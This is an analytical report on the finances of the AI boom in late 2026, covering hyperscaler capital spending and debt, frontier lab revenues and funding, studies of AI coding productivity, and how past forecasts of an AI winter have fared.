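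Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), written by an angel investor who tracks these figures, puts the increase over a year earlier at 84 percent, which implies about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion in 2026 by the end of September and planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from about $640 billion in their January plans.

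| Company | Capital spending, third quarter ($ billion) | Free cash flow, third quarter ($ billion) | Capital spending planned for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | Negative | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | About 45 | 18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |

Free cash flow is the cash a business produces minus its capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to draw on savings or raise money. The cash flow figures for Alphabet and Microsoft come from 罗 (2026), *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* ("Alphabet falls more than 9 percent after hours"), and Meta's comes from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Microsoft's capital spending is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' spending. This figure includes leases, and Microsoft's cash spending alone was $39.4 billion.

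These companies' older businesses are still very large. Meta (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, nearly all of it from advertising. But building now uses most of the companies' spare cash. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell 70 percent, to $62 billion. Amazon's fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, when it increased its purchases of property and equipment by $50.7 billion. Amazon (2026) reports that the twelve-month figure had turned negative by June 2026.

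TrendForce, a market research firm, tracks a wider group that also includes Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce expects the nine companies' capital spending to rise 106 percent to $957 billion in 2026, which implies about $465 billion in 2025. TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, having recently raised its growth forecast for that year from 50 to 60 percent.

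### What happened between October and December

AI shares dropped on 22 October, the day after Meta announced its results and a plan to create a new class of non-voting shares, partly to pay for future investment. Hof (2026), in *In AI, it's a tale of two diverging investor classes*, attributes the drop to worry about excessive spending on data centers. Shares in SpaceX, which has invested heavily in AI, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell steeply. Venture investors were still putting large sums into AI startups that week.

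Investors also distinguished between the large companies. On 28 October, Alphabet's shares fell more than 9 percent in after-hours trading after its revenue and profit missed forecasts. Microsoft's shares rose nearly 3 percent on faster growth in its cloud business and lower capital spending than analysts had expected.

The worst day came on 5 November, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent. The Next Web reported that this left the index about 12 percent below its October record. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the industry's downturn to fears of new regulation as well as anxiety about spending. The Nasdaq lost 3.8 percent over November. Chipmakers did much worse, with an index of their shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

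Some investors also lowered their forecasts for data center spending. On 11 November Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower told CNBC that this spending might total $3 trillion to $4 trillion by 2030, down from her firm's earlier projection of $7 trillion. If TrendForce is right about 2027, Link's new range would leave $1.5 trillion to $2.5 trillion for all the years after that, so annual spending would have to fall. But the two forecasts may not be comparable, because TrendForce counts all of the nine companies' capital spending and Link was speaking only of data centers.

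On 19 November the frontier lab Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq. It raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17 percent above their offer price of $83 on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) puts the valuation at more than $1.3 trillion, short of the $2 trillion investors had once expected.

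OpenAI had more trouble raising money. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that in September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It had since reduced its goal to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December the company had secured about $11 billion and postponed its own stock market listing to the first half of 2027.

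Some of the reasons apply only to OpenAI. Landymore reports that in September the company told investors to expect annualized revenue of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, compared with a quarterly loss of $567 million at Anthropic. At OpenAI's rate, $20 billion would cover about four and a half months of losses, although the company had also raised $122 billion earlier in the year.

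Investors were still funding frontier labs as a group. Anthropic's listing and the first part of OpenAI's round together raised about $92 billion, nearly as much as Beating counted for all frontier labs in 2025. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing.

### How data centers came to depend on debt

The largest cloud companies are borrowing to pay for a growing share of their construction. They issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, or about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that the industry, including chipmakers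 and data center operators, is borrowing more than the British government.

Bonds appear in a company's accounts as debt, but other arrangements mostly don't. BIS describes how a typical one works:

1. A technology company and its partners set up a separate company to build or buy a data center. The technology company usually owns a minority of it.
2. The new company borrows from private lenders, such as credit funds.
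3. The technology company signs a long lease or promises to buy computing power, and it may guarantee some of the debt.
4. The new company repays its lenders from the lease payments.

BIS calls this "shadow borrowing", because the technology company has taken on long-term obligations much like a loan. Meta, for example, owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will contribute about $8 billion and then pay to lease the buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029.

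On 26 November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank put the hyperscalers' debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees at just over $4 trillion. This is the total these companies could have to pay, not a forecast of losses. The Bank also found that the British financial system had so far been resilient and that trouble in one market had rarely spread widely.

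Financing is circular when suppliers help pay for their own customers' purchases. The chipmaker Nvidia has invested around $100 billion in its customers' shares and given them more than $530 billion in guarantees and promises to take over leases. *OpenAI's doom loop* (Blakeley, 2026), which cites these figures from the Financial Times, names OpenAI as a main beneficiary. If OpenAI could not pay its bills, Nvidia could have to pay some of them while also losing a large customer.

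### How the fall could reach researchers

**Borrowing becomes more expensive.** Lenders who doubt that data centers will pay off charge higher interest. A company that has to replace $10 billion of debt at 7 percent instead of 5 percent pays an extra $200 million a year, and it may take some of that from research. The effect would be slow for hyperscalers, because most of the bonds they issued in 2025 last more than five years. Microsoft is the best protected of the four large companies, since it still has cash left after its capital spending. CoreWeave is much more exposed because it is losing money and planned to borrow at least another $4 billion. Oracle is between them, since it has a profitable software business but does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year.

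Highly profitable companies could still cut research because they have already committed to so much other spending. At the end of September, Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion and another $152 billion in obligations such as leases that had not yet begun. Together these equal more than five years of capital spending at its 2026 rate. If revenue fell, Google would struggle to get out of many of these contracts, but it could quickly stop hiring researchers. Lucent, which cut research at Bell Labs as its revenue shrank, did not have building commitments on this scale.

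Smaller funding rounds directly threaten frontier labs that lose money and rely on investors. OpenAI is the clearest case, though a small startup without its fame or powerful suppliers would have fewer ways to raise emergency cash. Anthropic is safer for now because it raised money before conditions could get worse. Google DeepMind doesn't need outside investors as long as Alphabet is willing to fund it.

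A fall in a lab's value also reduces the reported profits of the companies that own shares in it. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's profits included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Alphabet's investment portfolio lost $8.7 billion in the third quarter. These gains and losses are mostly on paper, so a loss doesn't reduce the cash Amazon or Alphabet has to pay researchers, but it could make their managers less willing to invest more in a lab.

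**Researchers get less computing power.** A lab that raises less money than it planned has to use less computing, and it can postpone experiments more easily than service to paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing budget almost evenly between research and customers. If a lab planned to spend $8 billion on each and cut $2 billion entirely from research, its experiments would lose a quarter of their computing.

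Computing prices also affect research budgets, and in late 2026 they were rising. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that Oracle was renewing expiring contracts at a 20 percent premium. At CoreWeave, prices for older generations of Nvidia chips rose 30 to 50 percent in a quarter. After a 20 percent price increase, the same research budget buys one-sixth less computing. University groups that rent chips are badly exposed to such increases, while Google's researchers use their company's own chips and data centers.

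A deeper bust could instead lower the price of computing power. If frontier labs canceled large orders, cloud companies would have idle chips and might rent them out cheaply, as telecom carriers did with fiber after 2000. A university group with a secure grant could then run more experiments than before, even as researchers at the labs lost their jobs.

**Companies lay off researchers.** Startups that can't raise another round have little choice. Larger companies usually have other things to cut first, but a lower share price makes it harder for them to keep staff paid partly in shares. After a 30 percent fall, a company has to give an employee 43 percent more shares to provide the same value. Meta said its planned non-voting shares would help pay employees as well as fund investment. If only one lab is in trouble, its researchers can move to a rival, and the field may lose little. Anthropic,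 for example, could use the money from its listing to hire many people from OpenAI. But in a general fall, few rivals would be hiring.

**Governments have less money for grants.** Governments collect less tax on investors' gains when share prices fall, and less from companies when profits fall. A drop in AI investment could also slow the economy, since the Bank of England credits that investment with supporting global growth. Governments would have little room to borrow, because their debts have been growing faster than their economies and interest rates on government bonds in several rich countries are close to their highest in two decades. The Bank thinks AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing interest rates up, so the boom could already be making it more expensive for governments to fund research.

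Research grants depend only loosely on tax revenue, however. The US government can run a deficit, and Congress has kept the National Science Foundation's budget close to its earlier level despite White House requests for deep cuts. State universities are more exposed, because most states must balance their budgets and may cut university funding when tax revenue falls. Researchers with multiyear grants would be safe for a while. Damage to public research would therefore probably come a year or more after any cuts at the labs, and much of it would depend on political choices.

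As of early December 2026, the market fall had affected funding rounds but had not stopped data center construction. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had kept or raised their spending plans for the year, and Microsoft had lowered its by only $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data center capacity. Amazon and Alphabet said they would spend considerably more in 2027. These plans make a sudden cut in research at these companies less likely, but construction will continue to compete with research for their cash.

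### Opposition to data centers

Political opposition could slow construction even if investors regain confidence. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterm elections campaigned on household utility bills, which they blamed on data centers. Tangermann writes that lawmakers who ran against data centers will take control of Congress in early 2027. A federal limit on construction would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

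Local opponents of data centers don't have to wait for Congress, because each project needs land, building permits and a grid connection, and a local government can often delay or reject it by refusing a permit. The publication Transformer found that the issue of AI seemed to decide some local races and ballot measures in the midterms, though it had little effect on the elections overall. The chief executive of Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centers, named permits as a limit on construction, along with shortages of electricity and skilled workers.

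If Amazon or Alphabet could not build data centers as planned, it would keep cash that it could spend on researchers. But computing would stay scarce, and the owners of existing data centers could charge more for it. OpenAI and university groups would suffer most, because they depend heavily on other organizations' computing. Scarce computing might also favor narrow applications that run on small models, which would move research some way toward an AI autumn even if no funder had lost faith in general-purpose AI.

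### Unraveling or correction

Grace Blakeley, an economics writer, argued on 2 December that the boom's financing may be starting to break down. She thinks the money available for AI is running short, because large technology companies already make up about a third of the S&P 500 stock index and have borrowed heavily. Rising debt, Chinese competition, a scandal at Nvidia and threats to data center construction have made investors more careful. OpenAI could then enter a "doom loop" in which doubts about its losses make raising cash more expensive, increasing both the losses and the doubts. The trouble could spread quickly to other companies because of Nvidia's guarantees.

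The investor David Cahn is more hopeful in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (November 2026). He sees the market fall as a correction of overbuilding, with the technology still advancing. Investors in AI stand to gain if others accept this view, so it needs support from independent evidence.

Strong demand for computing power supports the hopeful side. CoreWeave's revenue rose 168 percent in a year, and its chief executive said it was "largely sold out through 2027". Oracle's AI chips were in use 97.9 percent of the time. Google's cloud revenue doubled, and Microsoft Azure's grew 48 percent. These figures count against Blakeley's claim that the boom is running out of steam. They are also hard to reconcile with Cahn's idea of overbuilding, since companies that have built too much usually have idle capacity and falling prices.

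Which of the two readings is right depends partly on where the cloud companies' customers get their money. A hospital that rents chips to run a useful product can pay from its revenue and will probably keep paying after a market fall. A frontier lab with large losses pays partly with investors' money, so its orders are only as secure as its next funding round. CoreWeave had an order backlog of about $132.5 billion and Oracle had one of $664 billion, and investors were already worried about Oracle's dependence on OpenAI. Microsoft's results contain an early warning, because its contracted future revenue from business customers hardly changed from the previous quarter, at $677 billion, and new bookings were 12 percent lower than a year earlier.

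If Blakeley is right, the first large research cuts would come at frontier labs, which do much of the most expensive general-purpose work. This could become an AI winter if Google and other profitable companies also cut back and governments did not fill the gap. If Cahn is right, construction would slow while the labs kept most of their researchers. The boom would then level off, but this would become an AI autumn only if funders also moved research money to narrow applications. Nothing in the market news from autumn 2026 suggests such a shift, since the largest new sum went to Anthropic, which makes general-purpose models.

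## Whether AI now delivers what its funders expect

Earlier cuts followed technical or commercial disappointment. The disappointment is technical if AI systems stop improving or never work well enough, and commercial if they work but don't earn or save enough to justify what funders spent on them. Lighthill's complaint was technical. He argued that methods that solved toy problems failed on real ones. Expert systems disappointed in both ways, because they were unreliable at the edge of their subject and expensive to maintain. In late 2026 the evidence is strongly against a technical disappointment, but a commercial one is a real possibility.

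### Whether the systems have stopped improving

Some researchers told the BBC in 2020 that progress was slowing, and similar doubts returned after GPT-5's release in August 2025. Several results from 2026 count against a plateau:

- **FrontierMath, September.** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of this mathematics test, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The best score at the tier's launch in July 2025 was about 5 percent. Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models.
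- **Navier–Stokes, September.** OpenAI published a solution to this famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.
- **Two more proofs, November.** The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

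In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four US Federal Reserve economists cite the Navier–Stokes result as a sign that AI is already speeding up research (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They also cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year.

Much valuable work, however, is not as easy to check as mathematical proofs and test answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. These early results predate the newest models.

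Investors could be disappointed if that gap lasts. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing and, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If AI continued to solve famous problems but could not run a research program, Anthropic could miss its own target while its models kept improving.

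### What programmers produce with AI

Software development is the most advanced commercial use of today's general-purpose models, so commercial value should appear there first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, sets of code changes that a programmer proposes adding to a project.

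The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI. To remove the effect of anything that influenced the whole company, they subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target. AI accounts for only part of the rise. The study's preferred estimate of AI's effect is 46 percent at the April 2026 level of use. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

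The gains were uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, although productive people may simply use AI more. Output rose 44 percent in code projects begun since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, though the rise in older ones could be due to chance. Many large companies depend on old code, so they may gain less than this company did. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit its use, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

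More code meant more work for reviewers. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that automated tools reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring but is only weak evidence about slower damage to the code.

The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same months, so each additional one cost about $45 in fees if AI caused the whole increase. That is cheap compared with a programmer's time if the additional code is worth having.

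Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked work closer to the point where it reaches customers. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

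| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step toward a finished product. The company that set the doubling target measured pull requests, an intermediate step, so it could meet the target while releasing far less than twice as much software.

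Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can substitute for the other at all. In a simplified version with equal weights, finished output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is the supply of code, H is the human work of reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises finished output by 21 percent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent, unless people did more reviewing and releasing or AI took over some of that work.

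Demirer and colleagues looked at new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, which could account for much of the commercial value.

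The two studies differ on whether better models help. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects with each generation of tools, and the timing of the effects matched major model launches. The study by He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three launches, but by the last one only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison. Both studies predate the models of late 2026.

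### Effects on the whole economy

Jason Furman, an economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that building data centers has raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by only about 0.3 percent. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75 percent of this went on imports, which don't add to US output. With the stock market boom included, the estimated gain is about 0.6 percent.

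Furman's figures count the demand that construction and higher share prices create but leave out any gain in productivity, so they don't measure how useful AI is. His estimate for construction would be much the same if every new chip sat idle. The figures are more useful for judging whether governments could keep paying for research after a bust. If construction fell back and the share gains disappeared, his model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, far short of a recession. Furman cautions that this is only one model.

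The evidence that AI has raised productivity is weak. Furman calls the signs of a gain from AI "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares two official measures for the year to the first quarter of 2026. Output per hour of work grew about 2.5 percent. Total factor productivity, which also accounts for the equipment workers use, grew only 0.07 percent after an adjustment for how hard companies were working their staff and machines. Carollo and colleagues also find a small effect so far and think the recent rise in productivity mostly has causes that predate generative AI.

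One reason is that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports Furman's view that perhaps 10 percent of companies have made large gains. Others have become less productive for now, because they have hired people to work out how to use AI and have gained little from it so far. He expects a "J-curve", in which productivity falls at first and then rises as these companies learn. This is plausible, but nobody can test it until productivity rises, because a technology that never raised productivity would look the same at the start.

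Furman's own experience is more favorable to AI than his figures. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35-person council did when he ran it. His opinion is informed, but it concerns one small office that produces reports and advice. If he is right, AI could already do far more than most employers use it for, and its small effect on the economy would be due more to slow adoption than to weak systems.

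### What the frontier labs earn

Customers are paying rapidly growing sums for AI, though the two largest independent labs are in very different positions:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue, second quarter of 2026** | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| **Revenue, third quarter** | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| **Adjusted operating margin, second quarter** | −150% | 19% |
| **Adjusted operating margin, third quarter** | −109% | 15% |

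The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and most of the Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The two companies' revenues are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

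OpenAI's operating margin of −109 percent means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50 a quarter earlier. Its adjusted operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, because the company was larger. If the margin keeps improving at this pace, OpenAI could break even within about a year, but its recent growth came partly from aggressive price cuts.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on the high price of computing bought at short notice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives a much larger net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, about five times revenue. Most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic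 did, and accountants record that increase as a loss. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion. The net loss is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic has disappointed commercially.

Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason for concern. The company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The plan makes sense only if sales keep growing fast, and quarterly growth had just slowed from 144 to 47 percent. Growing 47 percent in three months is exceptional by normal standards, but the company could still fall short of commitments this large.

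### Slow institutions and impatient funders

Kapoor and two colleagues expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but they argue that people and organizations will set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but companies still have to test them on patients, which takes years because of safety risks and regulation. Better models don't shorten this wait, so regulators and hospitals would have to find faster ways of testing. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier paper by two of the three, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet.

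If they are right, a funder's patience matters as much as the technology's value. Suppose an AI project will pay its funder $1 billion. An investor who wants a 15 percent annual return would pay $497 million today if the money were five years away, but only $187 million if it were twelve years away. A government that can borrow at 3 percent would value those two payoffs at $863 million and $701 million. The seven-year delay cuts the project's value by 62 percent for the investor and 19 percent for the government. The investor may therefore have good reason to leave a project that works and will pay in full.

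Slow adoption would therefore hurt startups and labs that depend on new funding rounds before it hurt government programs or Google. Labs that have committed to fixed spending on computing are also at risk, because they must pay whether or not hospitals and banks have reorganized their work to use AI.

Investors' impatience would not necessarily push money toward narrow applications. A program that designs drugs is narrow, but its drugs have to pass clinical trials before they can be sold. A general-purpose model that writes code can earn money within weeks, because software companies can use it without outside approval. Impatient investors would prefer uses that need little such approval, which now include some of the frontier labs' main products.

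Recent revenue growth is the main evidence against a strong version of this argument. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, so some organizations are changing very quickly. The company that set the doubling target also eased one of its own bottlenecks in less than a year by automating much of its code review. Institutions may delay AI by months in software and by a decade in medicine, so a funder's losses would depend heavily on which market it had invested in.

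### How a useful technology can still be overfunded

Funding depends on the returns funders expect, which productivity studies don't measure. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the data center buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, which is more, relative to the economy, than the railroad, highway or telecom booms. To earn 10 percent a year on that sum, the owners would need about $1 trillion in annual profit. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate, before costs. Data centers have many other customers, and revenue is growing fast, so this comparison doesn't prove that the money is lost. But AI could become extremely useful and still earn its funders much less than $1 trillion a year.

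Customers may also keep most of the benefit. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan. A programmer who pays less for the same help is just as productive, but the lab has less money for research. Strong competition between labs could therefore produce excellent productivity figures but poor returns.

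Weak productivity figures don't reliably predict cuts in research either. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. A lab in that position might cut almost anything else before research. Governments that want military strength or scientific prestige may also keep funding research regardless of productivity.

The studies are more useful for judging how likely customers are to abandon AI, as they abandoned expert systems. In software, the evidence suggests that many have good reason to stay, because AI saves expensive labor for a modest fee. But the bill rose about twentyfold in nine months at the company that He and colleagues studied, and neither study found that the additional code brought in more users or revenue. If managers see no such gains at their own companies, they can reduce the $856 a month at the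 next budget review, and the labs would lose income that now helps pay for their research.

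## Forecasts of a winter and how they have fared

Researchers, investors and writers have warned of another AI winter since at least 2018, and none had arrived by December 2026. This is weaker evidence against a winter than it looks, because most of the warnings didn't say by when a winter would come or what would count as one. Optimists who set dates have often been wrong too.

### Warnings without a date

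Forecasts of an AI winter are hard to judge partly because the term has several meanings. When AIhub (2020) asked seven AI experts about a possible winter, Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt listed three things it could mean: cooler expectations, less funding or a lack of progress. Steve Hanson of Rutgers University replied that people usually mean funding, and that government money drying up would be the serious sign. The best available yardstick is Stanford's private investment series, although much of that money doesn't pay for research.

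Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He thought hype put the field's funding at risk, and wrote that AI "could be in for a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding" if driverless cars proved unsafe or never became fully autonomous. Chawla, Nakov and colleagues (2022), in *Ten Years after ImageNet*, also named self-driving vehicles as a flagship project whose failure could bring on a winter.

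Self-driving did disappoint its investors, and its funding collapsed after 2021. Private investment in AI as a whole fell much less and soon recovered. Both papers said only that a downturn "could" follow, and neither set a deadline, so neither was strictly wrong. But neither would lead a reader to expect investors to abandon self-driving, the flagship application, for a while without abandoning AI.

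Marcus's larger fear was that researchers would spend too much effort on one accessible but limited class of models. Money has since concentrated on large models, much as he feared. But those models have also helped solve famous mathematical problems, and automated scientific discovery was one of the uses of AI he most hoped for.

In *AI and Its New Winter* (2020), Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, was more definite that "a new AI winter is coming", though he gave no date. He meant a period in which people drop their science-fiction speculations, investments "become more discerning" and journalists move on to another topic. Journalists did not move on, but investors arguably did become more discerning in 2022. They could do that without investing less in total, so Floridi's winter is compatible with what others call an autumn.

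*The Third AI Summer* (Kautz 2020), a lecture published in 2022, describes two earlier summers, one based on general problem solving and the other on knowledge engineering, and attributes the third to machine learning. The title may suggest that a third winter comes next, but that is too vague to score as a forecast of funding.

### Assurances without a date

Despite its title, *AI Winter Sets In* (2019) found "little sign of impending winter". Its reasons were that AI was earning significant revenue and that AI researchers depended less than before on government money. The conclusion has held for seven years, but the revenue argument has held only in part, since OpenAI still spent more than it earned in 2026 and needed investors to cover the difference. The article also said that severe earnings shortfalls at major AI companies could trigger a winter by turning the press against the field,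 and OpenAI's reduced revenue forecast is a mild version of such a shortfall.

Fenollosa went further in August 2025, calling a new winter "pretty much impossible" and an autumn the worst case. His main argument is that today's models would stay useful for decades even if they never improved by 1 percent. That is a good reason to expect people to keep using AI, but it gives little reason to expect research funding to continue, since people can use a model that is already good enough without paying anyone to improve it. Fenollosa also set no time limit, so his forecast can never be confirmed, though a deep fall in funding could disprove it.

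### Forecasts with a deadline

Unlike the other forecasts, the 2023 essay *The prospect of an AI winter* gave a specific probability, a 5 percent chance that annual global AI investment would fall by at least half by 2030. The essay replied to William Eden, who expected a winter because AI was unreliable, was running short of the computing power needed to improve further and would not be very profitable. Eden put the cost of a ChatGPT query at three to five times that of a Google search. The essay answered that chips' performance per dollar was doubling about every 2.1 years, which would close the gap in three to six years.

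Investment has not fallen by anything close to 50 percent since. But the level that would count as a winter has risen with the boom. Private investment reached $344.7 billion in 2025, so a fall to $172 billion would now qualify, even though that is more than investors put into AI in any year before 2025. The essay also reported an impression that investment in self-driving "hasn't declined much", when by Beating's count it was collapsing.

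*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a 2025 bet on a similar question between Remmelt and Marcus, an experienced trader (not Gary Marcus). Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus would pay $25,000 if there was one. Remmelt put the chance of a crash at about a quarter, so he expected to gain $2,500 on average. Marcus put it at about 4 percent, so he expected to gain $3,800. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to one in eight, which meant he expected to lose $1,250.

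Remmelt lost the bet early. It defined a crash as revenue falling short of set thresholds for at least two of three businesses: OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data center business. By early 2026, both labs had already earned more than their thresholds for the whole year. Remmelt had thought a crash was most likely to come from investors pulling back while customers largely kept paying. Because the bet measured revenue, he could have been right about that and still lost.

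Fortune's *Crystal ball will the AI bubble burst or balloon in 2026* (2026) collected predictions in January. Nnamdi Okike of the venture firm 645 Ventures expected capital to begin moving away from free-spending cloud companies and makers of general-purpose models by the end of the year, with lower valuations in 2027. This forecast is closer to an AI autumn than most of the warnings are. The predicted shift of capital looks wrong so far, since frontier labs raised record sums in 2026 and Amazon and Alphabet plan to spend more on building in 2027. Okike also expected investors to start scrutinizing AI companies' business models, which is consistent with the fall in share prices in October and November.

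Another contributor, John Kim of the software company Sendbird, argued that $200 billion of investment in one year would have to produce several trillion-dollar companies within five years, which normally takes decades. Ten months later Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking money at a similar valuation. Such valuations were easier to reach than Kim thought, though they could still collapse.

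### Forecasts of growth

Optimists have been more willing than pessimists to name dates. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can within 20 years, and they could not. Beating found that promoters of self-driving cars have kept very few of their dated promises. These failures are clearer than anything in the pessimists' record, partly because the pessimists made less risky forecasts.

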